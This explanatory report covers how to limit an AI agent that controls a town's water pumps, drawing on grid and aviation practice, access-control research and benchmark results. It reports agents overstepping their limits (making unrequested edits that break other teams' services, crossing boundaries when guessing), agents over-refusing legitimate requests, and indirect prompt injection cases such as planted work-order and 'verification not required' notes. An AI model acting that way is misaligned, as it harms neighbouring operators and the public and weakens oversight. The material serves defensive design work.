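In grid operation and aviation, one party has authority over each decision at any moment, and the people affected know who it is. It can be a machine, since TCAS has precedence for a few seconds at a time. Everyone must be able to identify the party with authority, so a distributor that agrees terms with the pump agent needs to know who at the water utility can change the agent's instructions and who can switch it off.

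Other parts of the rules depend on people working at about the same speed. The pump agent could send a question in a second, but a dispatcher would still need minutes to answer. If twenty agents phoned one dispatcher on a hot evening and each question took two minutes, the last would wait forty minutes for an answer. By then the reservoir that started at 51% would be well below its floor. Conditions agreed in advance, like letters of agreement between air traffic facilities, therefore matter more for agents than for people.

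An agent's speed also weakens checks that work well on people. An operator who makes a few changes an hour can make only one or two between half-hourly assessments, while an agent that makes one a minute can make thirty. The agent's owner could assess the system more often or limit the number and size of the changes the agent makes in any half hour.

TCAS is a weak precedent for letting a fast machine overrule a slow person, because its powers are very narrow. It tells pilots to climb or descend, or not to, under rules that engineers could test in advance, and authorities gave it precedence in advance too. A language-model agent that decides in the middle of an emergency to take precedence has none of these safeguards. Automatic load shedding is a closer model for the pump agent, because its designers settle in advance what will trigger it and which customers it will cut off.

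Training is harder to replace. On the North American grid, certified operators make real-time decisions. The recipient of an instruction may refuse it only on narrow grounds, and needs to know the equipment and the law well enough to recognise when those grounds apply. An agent could refuse a proper instruction because it has misread a safety rule, or obey a dangerous instruction because its data doesn't mention the danger. Repeating an instruction back would show that the agent had received the right words, but a language model can repeat a sentence perfectly and still act on it wrongly. Certification also assumes that the person who passed the examination is the person doing the job. A supplier can replace an agent's model overnight, so a similar scheme for agents would need to retest them after each change of model.

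Fear of blame discourages human operators from interfering with a neighbour's equipment, but it can also make them reluctant to cut off their own customers. The 2003 task force therefore recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines. An agent has no career to protect, so it might slow its own pumps sooner than a nervous human would. But as Desai and Riedl point out, penalties also don't deter software from exceeding its authority. Companies pay the grid's fines, which suits agents better, provided the company answers for whatever its agent does.

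The pump agent's town has no equivalent of a reliability coordinator, which oversees many parts of a single grid. The water utility and the electricity distributor belong to different industries with different regulators, so if they disagree at 6 pm about who should give way, no control room has authority over both. Their best substitute is to agree in advance which limits take priority and who decides in cases the agreement doesn't cover.

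### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes, for example by operating pumps, switches and valves. The main official guidance on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which is voluntary. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with Australia's cyber agency and seven other bodies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

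It states that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of people and property. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because trouble can escalate before anyone notices. It also states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Staff should keep the skills to run the plant by hand, and the plant should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.

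The guidance calls for logs that distinguish the AI's identity from those of ordinary users and machines, which is impossible while the pump agent uses the shared maintenance account. It also recommends designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to it. Such designs suit an agent that only gives advice, but an agent that runs pumps has to send commands into the network. The water utility would have to protect that connection and decide which changes a person must approve.

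CISA and its partners also want clear roles for everyone involved in the same project, including the operator, the AI's developer, the equipment supplier and any contractor who connects the two. They don't list the owner of a neighbouring system, such as the distributor, even though they recognise that AI can increase the risk of cascading failure. The grid and air traffic rules are much more useful here because they mainly cover relations between neighbours.

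In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partners, including CISA, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance specifically on agents. It covers information technology more generally, so it supplements the 2025 principles. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. It also warns that governance designed for people doesn't always work for autonomous agents.

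Read strictly, this advice would rule out the pump agent, because supplying a town with water is not a low-risk task. A utility could try to follow the advice by having the agent recommend pump settings for a person to approve. This would have little downside at 6 pm with the reservoir at 70%, because the overload is predictable and the operator has time to consider the plan. But with the reservoir at 51%, the operator would have at most twenty minutes to decide after the pumps slowed.

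## How can permissions limit the agent to its own system?

Grid operators and air traffic controllers stay within their own areas largely because they know the rules and are held accountable for breaking them. An agent's commands all pass through other software before reaching the equipment, so its principal can also use a program to block any command outside the agent's scope. This works even if the agent misunderstands its instructions or disagrees with them.

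In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", which is now called the principle of least privilege. They also wrote that access should require explicit permission, so that "the default situation is lack of access". Their principle of complete mediation adds that a system must check every access to every object.

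*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on securing coding agents, quotes Saltzer and Schroeder and observes that such agents routinely reverse the default, because once installed they inherit whatever access to files, credentials and networks is available. The pump agent is in much the same position, because it can operate the tie switch though no one decided that it should. Checking its pump commands wouldn't help if it could also open a command line on the control computer and log in to the distributor's system from there.

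### Roles, attributes and capabilities

Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs. The water utility might define a "pump operator" role that can start, stop and adjust the five pumps, and assign that role to the agent. This is easy to manage, but most roles were designed for people, whose jobs are broad. If the utility's human pump operators also adjust the chlorine dose, an agent given their role can too, unless someone defines a narrower one. The shared maintenance account works like a very broad role, since whoever logs in gets every permission a maintenance engineer might need.

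Attribute-based access control allows or denies each request based on facts about the requester, the action, the equipment and the circumstances. One rule might allow a command only if the agent's principal owns the equipment. That would exclude the tie switch, and any switch the distributor installs later, without anyone having to list them. But the rule depends on accurate records. If the asset register wrongly listed the water utility as the tie switch's owner, the rule would allow the command.

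A capability is an unforgeable reference to one object, combined with the right to do certain things to it, like a key that opens a single door. The pump agent would start with five capabilities, one for each pump. It would have no capability for the switch, so nobody would need to write a rule against operating it.

Capabilities are particularly useful when several agents share a job. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a team of coding agents in which one agent, whose only job is to run tests, tries to write to a source file. A general policy for the whole team allows this because the file isn't on its list of forbidden places. A tighter policy, generated for the task, also allows it because the task involves changing source files. When each agent holds its own capabilities, the system blocks the write because the test-running agent has no capability for writing. A waterworks that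 gave its pump agent and its dosing agent one shared policy would have the same problem, because each could do the other's job.

### The shared account as a confused deputy

Norm Hardy described a related failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write to a system directory to record usage statistics. The directory also contained the company's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. The company had given the compiler this permission to record statistics, but nothing in the system stopped the compiler from using it to carry out the user's request.

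The maintenance account could turn the pump agent into a confused deputy. When the agent sends a command to close the tie switch, the distributor's system checks only whether the account may operate the switch. The account has that permission because maintenance engineers need it, so the system accepts the command even though it serves the water utility, which has no right to operate the switch. An outsider could exploit this by adding "close the tie switch before 6 pm" to a work order that the agent reads. Hiding instructions in data that an agent will process is called indirect prompt injection.

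Hardy's remedy was to use capabilities, which would require the user to give the compiler the right to write to the output file along with the request. Users can't give a right they don't have. Similarly, if the pump agent had to use the water utility's rights for every command, it couldn't operate the switch.

Software for building agents often makes this confusion more likely. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) finds that common frameworks by default treat access to a tool as permission to use it. Telling the model about its limits helps but is not enough. *SudoBench* (2026) pairs requests an agent should carry out with requests it should refuse. On its confused-deputy tasks, models scored 4.9% on average without information about authorisation and 51.8% when they knew the scopes.

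### A policy for the pump agent

The water utility should first give the agent its own account, as the CISA guidance on distinguishing AI identities implies, and remove the maintenance password from anywhere the agent can read it. The utility can then write a policy for the new account. In the version below, F1 is the feeder that supplies the five pumps. Each pump draws at most 0.8 MW, so together they draw at most 4 MW.

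```
forbid  operate_switch(switch, position)
allow   set_pump_power(pump, megawatts)
        when pump in [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and 0 <= megawatts <= 0.8
allow   read_reservoir_level()
allow   read_feeder_load(feeder)
        when feeder == "F1"
allow   message_distributor(text)
deny everything else
```

Suppose at 6 pm the agent sends `set_pump_power(3, 0.4)` to halve the power of pump 3. The checking program first looks for a "forbid" rule covering this tool and finds none. It then finds the "allow" rule and fills in the values. Pump 3 is on the list and 0.4 is between 0 and 0.8, so the program passes the command to the pump. Four more such commands bring the total power down to 2 MW.

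If the agent instead issues `operate_switch("tie", "closed")`, the program finds the "forbid" rule, blocks the command and returns an error. The last line of the policy would have blocked the command anyway, but the explicit prohibition guards against later mistakes, such as a new rule that allows every command beginning with "operate".

The program would also block the switch command if the reservoir were at 51%, however good the agent's reasons. But it would let the agent run all five pumps at full power through the evening peak, which would overload the feeder, because the policy limits which equipment the agent operates, not the effects elsewhere.

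### Policies that change during a task

The form of the pump policy comes from Progent, a system that checks an agent's tool calls. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) designed Progent for assistants whose tasks vary too much for anyone to write all the policies by hand. A language model reads the user's request and writes an initial policy. As the agent works, the model proposes changes to the policy based on what the agent has found. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against the current policy.

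An attacker who can influence what the agent reads might trick the model into proposing a looser policy. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old one didn't. An SMT solver, a program that settles questions about logical formulas, checks this without any judgement by a language model. Lowering a pump's limit from 0.8 to 0.4 MW would pass. Letting the agent read a second feeder would need approval, from a person or from a rule set up beforehand.

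Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On another test, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These tests used a deliberately careless setting in which Progent approved every expansion automatically. When a security-conscious person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval.

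Most of these runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models resist such attacks better on their own, so Progent has fewer to prevent. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, Progent cut the share from 6.8% to 0.5%.

The pump agent's reason for using the switch comes from its own calculations, not from an attacker. This doesn't affect the checking program, but it could affect the model that writes the policy. Progent instructs that model to permit tools that are relevant to the user's request, and the tie switch is highly relevant to keeping the reservoir full. It would be safer to use Progent's "generic" policies, which people write and which stay fixed throughout the run. Several parties can each contribute a policy, and a lower-priority policy can't undo a higher-priority prohibition. The distributor could give its ban on switch commands the highest priority.

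A policy for physical equipment should limit the agent's permissions but also protect some of them from removal. Shi and colleagues treat narrowing a policy as safe because it only removes permissions. That is reasonable for an e-mail assistant, where a missing permission usually just leaves a task unfinished. But if an automatic update limited every pump to half power and the reservoir then neared its minimum level, the agent would need approval to speed the pumps up again.

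When Progent blocks an agent, the agent receives a default message to "try other tools or arguments" and carry on. This suits an agent distracted by planted instructions, but it could lead the pump agent to look for another way to reach the switch. Policy writers can replace the message, so the pump agent's version could state that the distributor owns the switch and accepts requests through its control room.

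*The Agent Access Model*, by Silverlock, from the internet company Cloudflare, proposes a stricter rule on expansion. Each task gets its own temporary credential, which expires by the time the task ends. A person first writes a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, the system works out what the template, the person or service that started the task and the agent's own service all permit, then applies the resource owner's policies. Nothing can raise the resulting limit during the task, so if the agent needs more access, somebody has to authorise a new task.

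The system can lower the ceiling on an agent's permissions during a task, however, through a mechanism that Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. In his example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night. When the agent requests the report, the system closes the agent's connections to the processor and to a support service before handing over the contents. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to send the full account history to the support service. The agent tries to obey but no longer has permission. If it tries to connect directly instead, a separate check on network traffic stops it.

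For the pumps, Cloudflare's calculation would remove the switch from the agent's permissions even if the maintenance account still had access to it, because neither the template nor the utility's own operator has authority over it. But the model suits tasks that end, and a waterworks runs continuously. The utility would have to divide the agent's work into shifts and have ordinary automation ready in case a credential expires at 7 pm and nobody is available to renew it. Silverlock presents a design but reports no measurements of how well it works.

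### Finding the smallest sufficient permission

Least privilege requires someone to work out the fewest permissions an agent needs. Services such as Gmail and Slack offer outside programs fixed bundles of permissions, known technically as scopes, each covering a set of commands. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) calculate which scopes an agent needs for a given plan.

MiniScope takes the list of commands in each bundle from the service's public documentation. If one bundle contains every command in another and more besides, it ranks as broader. The program then chooses bundles so as to minimise

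∑ cost(v) × x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if it selects bundle v and 0 if not, and cost(v) is the number of commands in the bundle. At least one selected bundle must cover each command in the plan.

Choosing the narrowest bundle for each command can give the agent more commands than choosing one larger bundle. Suppose the pump agent has to read a pump's setting and change it. One bundle of three commands includes the one for reading the setting, another bundle of three different commands includes the one for changing it, and a third bundle of four includes both. The two smaller bundles together give the agent six commands, while the third gives it four.

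If the user hasn't granted the necessary permissions, MiniScope asks for them. As on a phone, the user can allow access once, for the session or always, or refuse. The agent never sees the user's real credentials, which MiniScope attaches to a command only after checking it. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for permission on between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. It added at most 7% to running time. Zhu and colleagues also used their method to find six real connectors that requested more access than they needed.

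MiniScope can't separate commands within a bundle or limit the values they take. If the pump supplier sold one "pump control" bundle, the agent could set pump 3 to any power the equipment would accept. The utility would also need a policy like the one above.

Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the published permission tables for Google's services and for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's office services. For about 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google ones, two or more sets of permissions were minimal, and none contained another. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the figures don't show how often working agents encounter this problem.

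For example, a program that reads the details of a Google BigQuery database project can use either of two permissions. The first covers 286 commands, 144 of which change something, and the second covers 565, 61 of which do. The first would rank better on MiniScope's count because it covers fewer commands, but a cautious owner might prefer the second because fewer of its commands make changes. In a waterworks, the choice might be between full control of one pumping station and control of only the pumps at every station. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, since the choice depends on which risk matters more.

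### Access control for agents in a cloud network

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a system in daily use on a major cloud provider's network. The network spans hundreds of data centres, and one wrongly configured device can cause a regional outage. More than 20 specialised agents help to diagnose and fix faults in the network.

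The system denies every request by default and allows one only if it passes checks at all five levels. The table lists the paper's examples and possible equivalents at the waterworks.

| Level | In the cloud network | For the pump agent |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Must belong to an approved security group | Must be one of the water utility's registered agents |
| Tool | May use the network-map service but not the device controller | May use the pump controller but not the switch controller |
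| Function | May read a device's details but not change its configuration | May set a pump's power but not its safety cut-out |
| Parameter | May not name a production environment | At most 0.8 MW per pump |
| Context | Only during an active incident, on at most ten devices | Only during its shift, with at most ten changes an hour |

Most of the refusals come from limits on parameters. Malik and colleagues consider these limits essential even for read-only commands, because an agent that could query any device could map the entire network. Tools outside an agent's list don't appear in the text the model receives, but agents still regularly try to call tools they don't have, which the team attributes to the models hallucinating capabilities.

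Each request carries a compound identity made up of a token from the person who started or delegated the work, the agent's own identity, and details such as the incident that prompted the request. The agent gets only the access that all three permit, so it can never do more than the person could. At the waterworks, this would largely solve the confused-deputy problem, since the utility's shift operator has no access to the tie switch. The distributor's log would also show who was behind each command.

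The agents can change some monitoring and office tools, subject to each tool's rules, but can't directly alter the core platform or any network device. When an agent finds that a device needs changing, it asks for a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. Several people must approve the riskiest changes, and an agent can't start that process. These limits are much tighter than the pump policy above, which lets the agent set pump power itself.

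Playbooks would be useful at the boundary between the two utilities. The distributor could write one that checks its work permits, confirms that the other line has spare capacity, closes the tie switch for three hours and then reopens it. The distributor could then let the pump agent request the playbook under stated conditions. That would keep the pumps at full power without giving the agent control of the switch.

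In the cloud system, the team that runs each tool also writes that tool's access policy, in a file that other engineers review. When the provider switched from a central arrangement to this one, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. A change takes effect within 30 seconds of approval. With the same control, a distributor could withdraw the pump agent's permission as soon as it sent out a crew.

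Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised changes over eight months. The system detected 47 attempts to gain extra access, known as privilege escalation, and blocked them all. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. If that rate applied to the agents' roughly 450 daily operations, the system would wrongly refuse one or two a day.

The absence of unauthorised changes is weaker evidence than it appears, because harmful changes that a careless policy allowed would not be counted as unauthorised. The agents also had no direct way to alter network devices. Without a comparison group, the results can't show how much each of the five levels contributed. But they show that agents can do useful work under such limits in a large, live network, which the simulated tests of Progent and MiniScope can't establish.

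One of the four limitations Malik and colleagues acknowledge is that the person delegating the work must have an active session, which is awkward for incidents after hours. At the waterworks, an agent might lose its authority over the pumps overnight because the shift operator has logged out.

The system also checks parameters by matching patterns in text, and patterns can't capture every condition that matters. A pattern can confirm that a command names one of the five pumps, but not that nobody is working on a line. When one agent acts on another's output, their individual policies don't fully settle how much the second should trust the first. Finally, the system relies on the teams that own the tools to write the policies, and a small-town distributor might not know enough about security to write them correctly.

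### Permissions that are too tight or too loose

The main objection to all these systems is that tight permissions block necessary work, while loose ones let an agent overstep. There is good evidence for both problems.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with no restrictions and then under security policies like those of large organisations. The strictest policy limited which internet addresses the agents could reach, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most. Agents seldom gave up early when blocked, and the additional failures were mostly runs that timed out or produced wrong answers.

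Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because they required something the policy prohibited. The other 82 could still be solved, though the researchers had to write new solutions for 32 of them. So most of the drop in success came from agents failing to find permitted solutions that existed. The agents weren't told about the restrictions and discovered them only through error messages, so they might have done better with a copy of the policy.

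These restrictions were also general rather than fitted to the tasks. Mistaken refusals were far rarer in Malik and colleagues' network, probably in part because the people who ran each tool wrote its policy with particular agents in mind. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that much of the problem with tight permissions comes from policies that don't fit the job.

An owner can't count on an agent to leave an unnecessary permission unused. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on requests that left out important details. The agents mostly guessed and carried on, and between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. The agents were barely less likely to take an action when there were signs that it could have wide effects.

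In ordinary operation, permissions that are too tight are easier to correct than ones that are too loose. A refused pump command produces an error that someone can investigate the same day, whereas an unneeded permission can go unnoticed until the agent uses it. Silverlock proposes reviewing the records of past tasks to find both kinds of mistake. A person would approve any change, which would apply only to future tasks. He warns against granting access because of repeated refusals alone, since an attacker can cause them at will.

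He also warns that an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency. Suppose the policy lets the agent run the pumps above their normal limit during a major fire. After a year without one, a reviewer who judged permissions by their use would recommend removing that permission. The utility should also test its policy on rare cases, such as the evening when the reservoir starts at 51%. It should decide in advance which extra permissions apply in those cases and who can activate them.

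### Asking a model to choose the permissions

Writing a good policy takes time and expertise, so an agent that could work out which permissions it needs would be convenient. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) introduces AuthBench, which tests whether models can do this on 120 realistic computer tasks. A model receives the instructions and a view of the system, and decides which files the agent may read, write or run. The benchmark compares the model's answers with permissions that people have reviewed, then checks whether the agent can finish the task and whether attacks succeed.

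Leading models often left out permissions that a task needed while also granting some that were unnecessary or exposed sensitive files. Making a model more cautious overall would therefore fix the excess permissions but leave out more of the needed ones. Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem either. It only led each model to make one kind of mistake more consistently, writing policies that were either too broad or too tight to work.

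Results improved when the model worked in two steps, first simulating the task to list everything it might need, then critically reviewing each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and made attacks less successful for every model tested.

Models do much better at choosing permissions from a list than at writing the list themselves. Xu offered six leading models a mixture of minimal and larger permissions, and they picked a minimal one 99% of the time. Even then, for 22.1% of their choices, another option was at least as good on all four measures of risk and better on at least one. Zhu and colleagues found that commercial models asked to select the smallest permissions did so only 70 to 83% of the time, and open-source models 20 to 34%. Their solver calculates the smallest permissions once it has the plan and the documentation.

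*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested agents in simulated companies. Two versions of Gemini 4 read protected records too early in about a third of the cases where they lacked authorisation. Two versions of GPT-6.2 rarely did that, but refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of legitimate requests. In a separate set of 12 tasks, the researchers told four models which checks to make, but not the results of those checks. Without this help, the models handled both the authorised and the unauthorised version correctly in 30.6% to 86.1% of tasks, depending on the model. With it, all four did so in at least 97.2%. The models could apply the rules well once they knew which ones mattered. A water utility could therefore let a model draft the pump policy if engineers from both companies list the checks, beginning with who owns each piece of equipment.

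## What if an action inside the agent's own system affects another?

The policy in the previous section stops the pump agent from operating the distributor's switch, but the agent can still overload the distributor's feeder with its own pumps. Suppose it halves their power at 6 pm, which keeps the feeder at 19 MW. By 8 pm the reservoir has fallen from 70% to 64%, so the agent sets all five pumps back to 0.8 MW each. Other customers still draw 17 MW, so the feeder reaches 21 MW. The policy allows these five commands, as it would in the afternoon, when other customers draw 15 MW and the same commands do no harm.

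Permitted actions also cause harm in experiments. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) put two agents to work on one collection of code. Each owned some of the files and couldn't write to the other's. An agent that needed a change in the other's file had to ask a reviewer, whom the researchers made unavailable. In 58.8% of runs across four models, the file's owner made at least one such change as a favour, though nobody had told it to help. Its permissions covered every edit. In some tasks, the obvious edit would break an absent third team's service. In those tasks, 43.7% of the favours did break it, even though a safe edit was always available. The rate was at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and as high as 75.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

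In tests with one model, the favours stopped when the researchers told agents to edit only what their own task required. That instruction wouldn't prevent the overload at 8 pm, because restarting the pumps is part of the pump agent's own task.

### A limit on the restart

The feeder can carry 20 MW and other customers draw 17 MW, which leaves 3 MW for the pumps, or 0.6 MW each. This limit has little effect on the water utility. If the reservoir's losses shrink in proportion to the increase in pump power, the reservoir ends the peak at 62.5%, compared with 64% after a full restart.

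The distributor could write the limit into its connection agreement, the contract that sets the terms on which a customer draws power:

```
from 18:00 to 21:00:  total power of pumps 1 to 5 <= 3 MW
at other times:       total power of pumps 1 to 5 <= 4 MW
exception:            the control room has agreed a higher figure
```

The rule limits the total, so the agent can still run three pumps at 0.8 MW and switch two off. To enforce the limit, the checking program has to add up what all five pumps would draw after each command. Starting from 2 MW, the first command brings the total to 2.4 MW and the second to 2.8 MW. The third would bring it to 3.2 MW, so the program blocks it. But if the program used a minute-old reading, each command would seem to bring the total to only 2.4 MW, and all five would pass.

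The rule also applies at 6 pm, when pumps left at full power would break it without any new command. A program that only checks commands would miss this, so the utility also needs one that monitors the total and lowers it.

Fixed hours don't help if the peak runs late. The agreement could instead tie the limit to the feeder's current load:

pump power ≤ 20 − (feeder load − current pump power)

At 8 pm this gives 20 − (19 − 2), again 3 MW. This version adapts to the actual load, but it works only if the reading is accurate and no other customer is using the same spare capacity.

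### Simulating an action before carrying it out

The pump limit is simple because it applies to one line with a known rating. In a network with many routes, opening one line can overload another some distance away, and there are too many combinations to list a limit for each. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a program that simulates each command before releasing it.

The agent has no login for the grid's equipment and can only send proposals. TwinGridShield first checks that a proposal is one of four known commands (change a generator's output, open a line, cut off some load or do nothing), names real equipment and contains numbers within range. The program then applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state and calculates the flow on every line using a DC power flow, a simplified calculation that covers active power but not voltage.

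Next, TwinGridShield compares the result with a set of limits. The grid must stay in one piece, every line and generator must stay within its rating, and cuts in load must stay within fixed budgets, including one for critical customers. If x is the current state, a the action, f(x, a) the predicted state and S the set of states that meet every limit, the program releases a well-formed command only if

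f(x, a) ∈ S

Otherwise it sends nothing to the equipment, lists the limits the command would break, and refers the matter to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

If its designers added pump commands, TwinGridShield could handle the restart in the same way. If the agent proposed a 4 MW restart and the simulation predicted a load of 21 MW on the feeder, 1 MW over its rating, the program would block the command. It would allow a second proposal for 3 MW.

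Rafy tested TwinGridShield on a standard model network with 14 nodes and 20 lines. In 500 trials representing an attack, a random generator standing in for the agent proposed 421 unsafe actions. A check of the commands' form alone let all 421 through, and a filter for suspicious phrases let through 210. TwinGridShield let through none, and it blocked no safe commands in the whole experiment. Half of its checks took 0.18 milliseconds or less.

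As Rafy acknowledges, the same grid model determined which actions counted as unsafe and which ones to block, so this result only confirms that the program applies its own rule correctly. A second test is more informative because the real grid differed from the model. TwinGridShield accepted 5.63% of the unsafe actions when each load was up to 20% off, and 30.09% when the lines' real ratings were 20% lower than the model assumed. Errors in the loads partly cancel out, but overstated ratings all make the grid look safer than it is. Similarly, if the pumps' feeder could really carry only 19 MW, a restart at 3 MW would overload it.

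A safety margin would catch more of these cases, but it would also block more safe commands. Rafy tested only one action at a time, and the DC calculation can't detect voltage problems.

### When the checker and the agent share the same data

Even a perfect simulation gives wrong answers if its data are wrong. Suppose the feeder's sensor reads 18 MW at 8 pm when the true load is 19 MW. The agent subtracts its own 2 MW, concludes that other customers draw 16 MW, and proposes running the pumps at 4 MW. A checker that uses the same sensor predicts a total of exactly 20 MW and approves, but the true total would be 21 MW.

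Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured this problem on a simulated local power network with 123 nodes and 26 solar installations. Solar output raises the voltage nearby, so the operator holds some of the output back, and an agent asks to release it. A request is unsafe if it would push the voltage anywhere on the network more than 5% above its nominal value. The checker used only measurements and records, while a separate program with access to the network's true state scored the outcome. Xia deliberately generated requests close to the limit.

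A simulated attacker then falsified the data that the solar installations reported through cloud services. The largest change to any reported voltage was typically about half a percent, and the results of the usual statistical tests for bad data barely changed. A checker that combined those tests with a full power-flow simulation approved 3% of unsafe requests when the data were unaltered and 95% under attack. With a safety margin of 0.5%, it still approved 71% of unsafe requests under attack, and it rejected about half of all safe requests even when the data were unaltered.

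Xia's alternative uses evidence that the attacker doesn't control. The checker finds the four points where the simulation predicts the largest rise in voltage, reads the electricity meters there, and adds the predicted rise to each reading. It rejects the request if any of these sums exceeds the limit. Otherwise it first releases a quarter or half of the requested power and compares the measured rise with the prediction. This checker approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under the same attack. It also rejected 22% of safe requests, all of them within 1% of the limit.

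The extra readings helped much less when Xia added them to the checker's overall estimate of the network, where the false data largely outweighed them. At the same rate of false rejections, the checker approved 32% of unsafe requests when it used this estimate and 8% when it compared the readings directly with the limit.

An attacker who knew how the new checker worked did better, getting 87% of unsafe requests through. The attacker reported that the solar installations were already near full output, which made the simulation predict too small a rise. Xia reduced the figure to 20% by calculating the rise from the operator's own commands instead.

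Three Claude models also took the agent's role, with access to the meters. They usually read the meters without being told to, and none caused a violation under attack. But when Xia planted a note saying that verification wasn't required, two of the three approved unsafe requests. The checker running outside the agent blocked those approvals.

A small town's utilities may be more likely to have wrong records than to face a skilled attacker, and some of those errors are harder to catch. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the network's three phases, Xia's checker still approved 12% of unsafe requests. The records that misled the simulation also listed which phase each meter was on. For the pumps, a separate meter at the distributor's substation would be a useful second source if its readings didn't come through the faulty sensor's data system.

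### Penalties for side effects

TwinGridShield and Xia's checker both need somebody to specify the limits that matter. Older reinforcement learning research tried to avoid this by looking for a general penalty for disturbing the world. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* defines a side effect as a change caused by an AI system's actions that its objective didn't specify. For example, a robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly may break a vase on the way. The penalty was meant to protect the vase without anyone having to list it in advance.

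Such a penalty compares the state of the world with a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent in a sushi restaurant. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the agent has a reason to take a dish away from a hungry customer, because eating the sushi is irreversible. If the baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken anyway. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, and project both outcomes forward to catch delayed effects.

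Relative reachability is the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it receives a larger penalty.

Attainable utility preservation, introduced by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The agent then maximises

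R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = ∑ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = ∑ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the pump agent has two auxiliary goals, filling the reservoir by midnight and being ready to pump hard if there is a fire. It has learned that an overload can disconnect the feeder, which would make both goals harder to achieve. The values below are invented for illustration.

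| Action at 8 pm | Task reward | Q, full by midnight | Q, ready for a fire | Penalty / scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 2 MW | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Restart at 3 MW | 5 | 11 | 10 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| Restart at 4 MW | 6 | 4 | 2 | 14/20 = 0.70 |

With λ = 2, staying at 2 MW scores 4.0, restarting at 3 MW scores 4.9 and restarting at 4 MW scores 4.6. The agent therefore restarts at 3 MW, without anyone having to tell it the feeder's limit. But if λ is below about 1.5, it restarts at full power, and if λ is above 20, it doesn't restart at all.

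The auxiliary goals don't have to relate to what the designer cares about. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in one of the tests. Most goals become harder to reach when something important breaks, so an agent can detect the damage with almost any set of goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later extended the method to larger simulated worlds, using a single random goal (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*).

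The method works less well at 6 pm, when the pumps are at full power and doing nothing would overload the feeder. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. Slowing the pumps would keep the feeder running and so improve the agent's prospects, but the formula penalises any change in those prospects, even an improvement. Turner and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that an agent about to be switched off gains nothing by preventing it, but the formula can't distinguish that kind of self-protection from saving a feeder.

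### Counting other agents' interests

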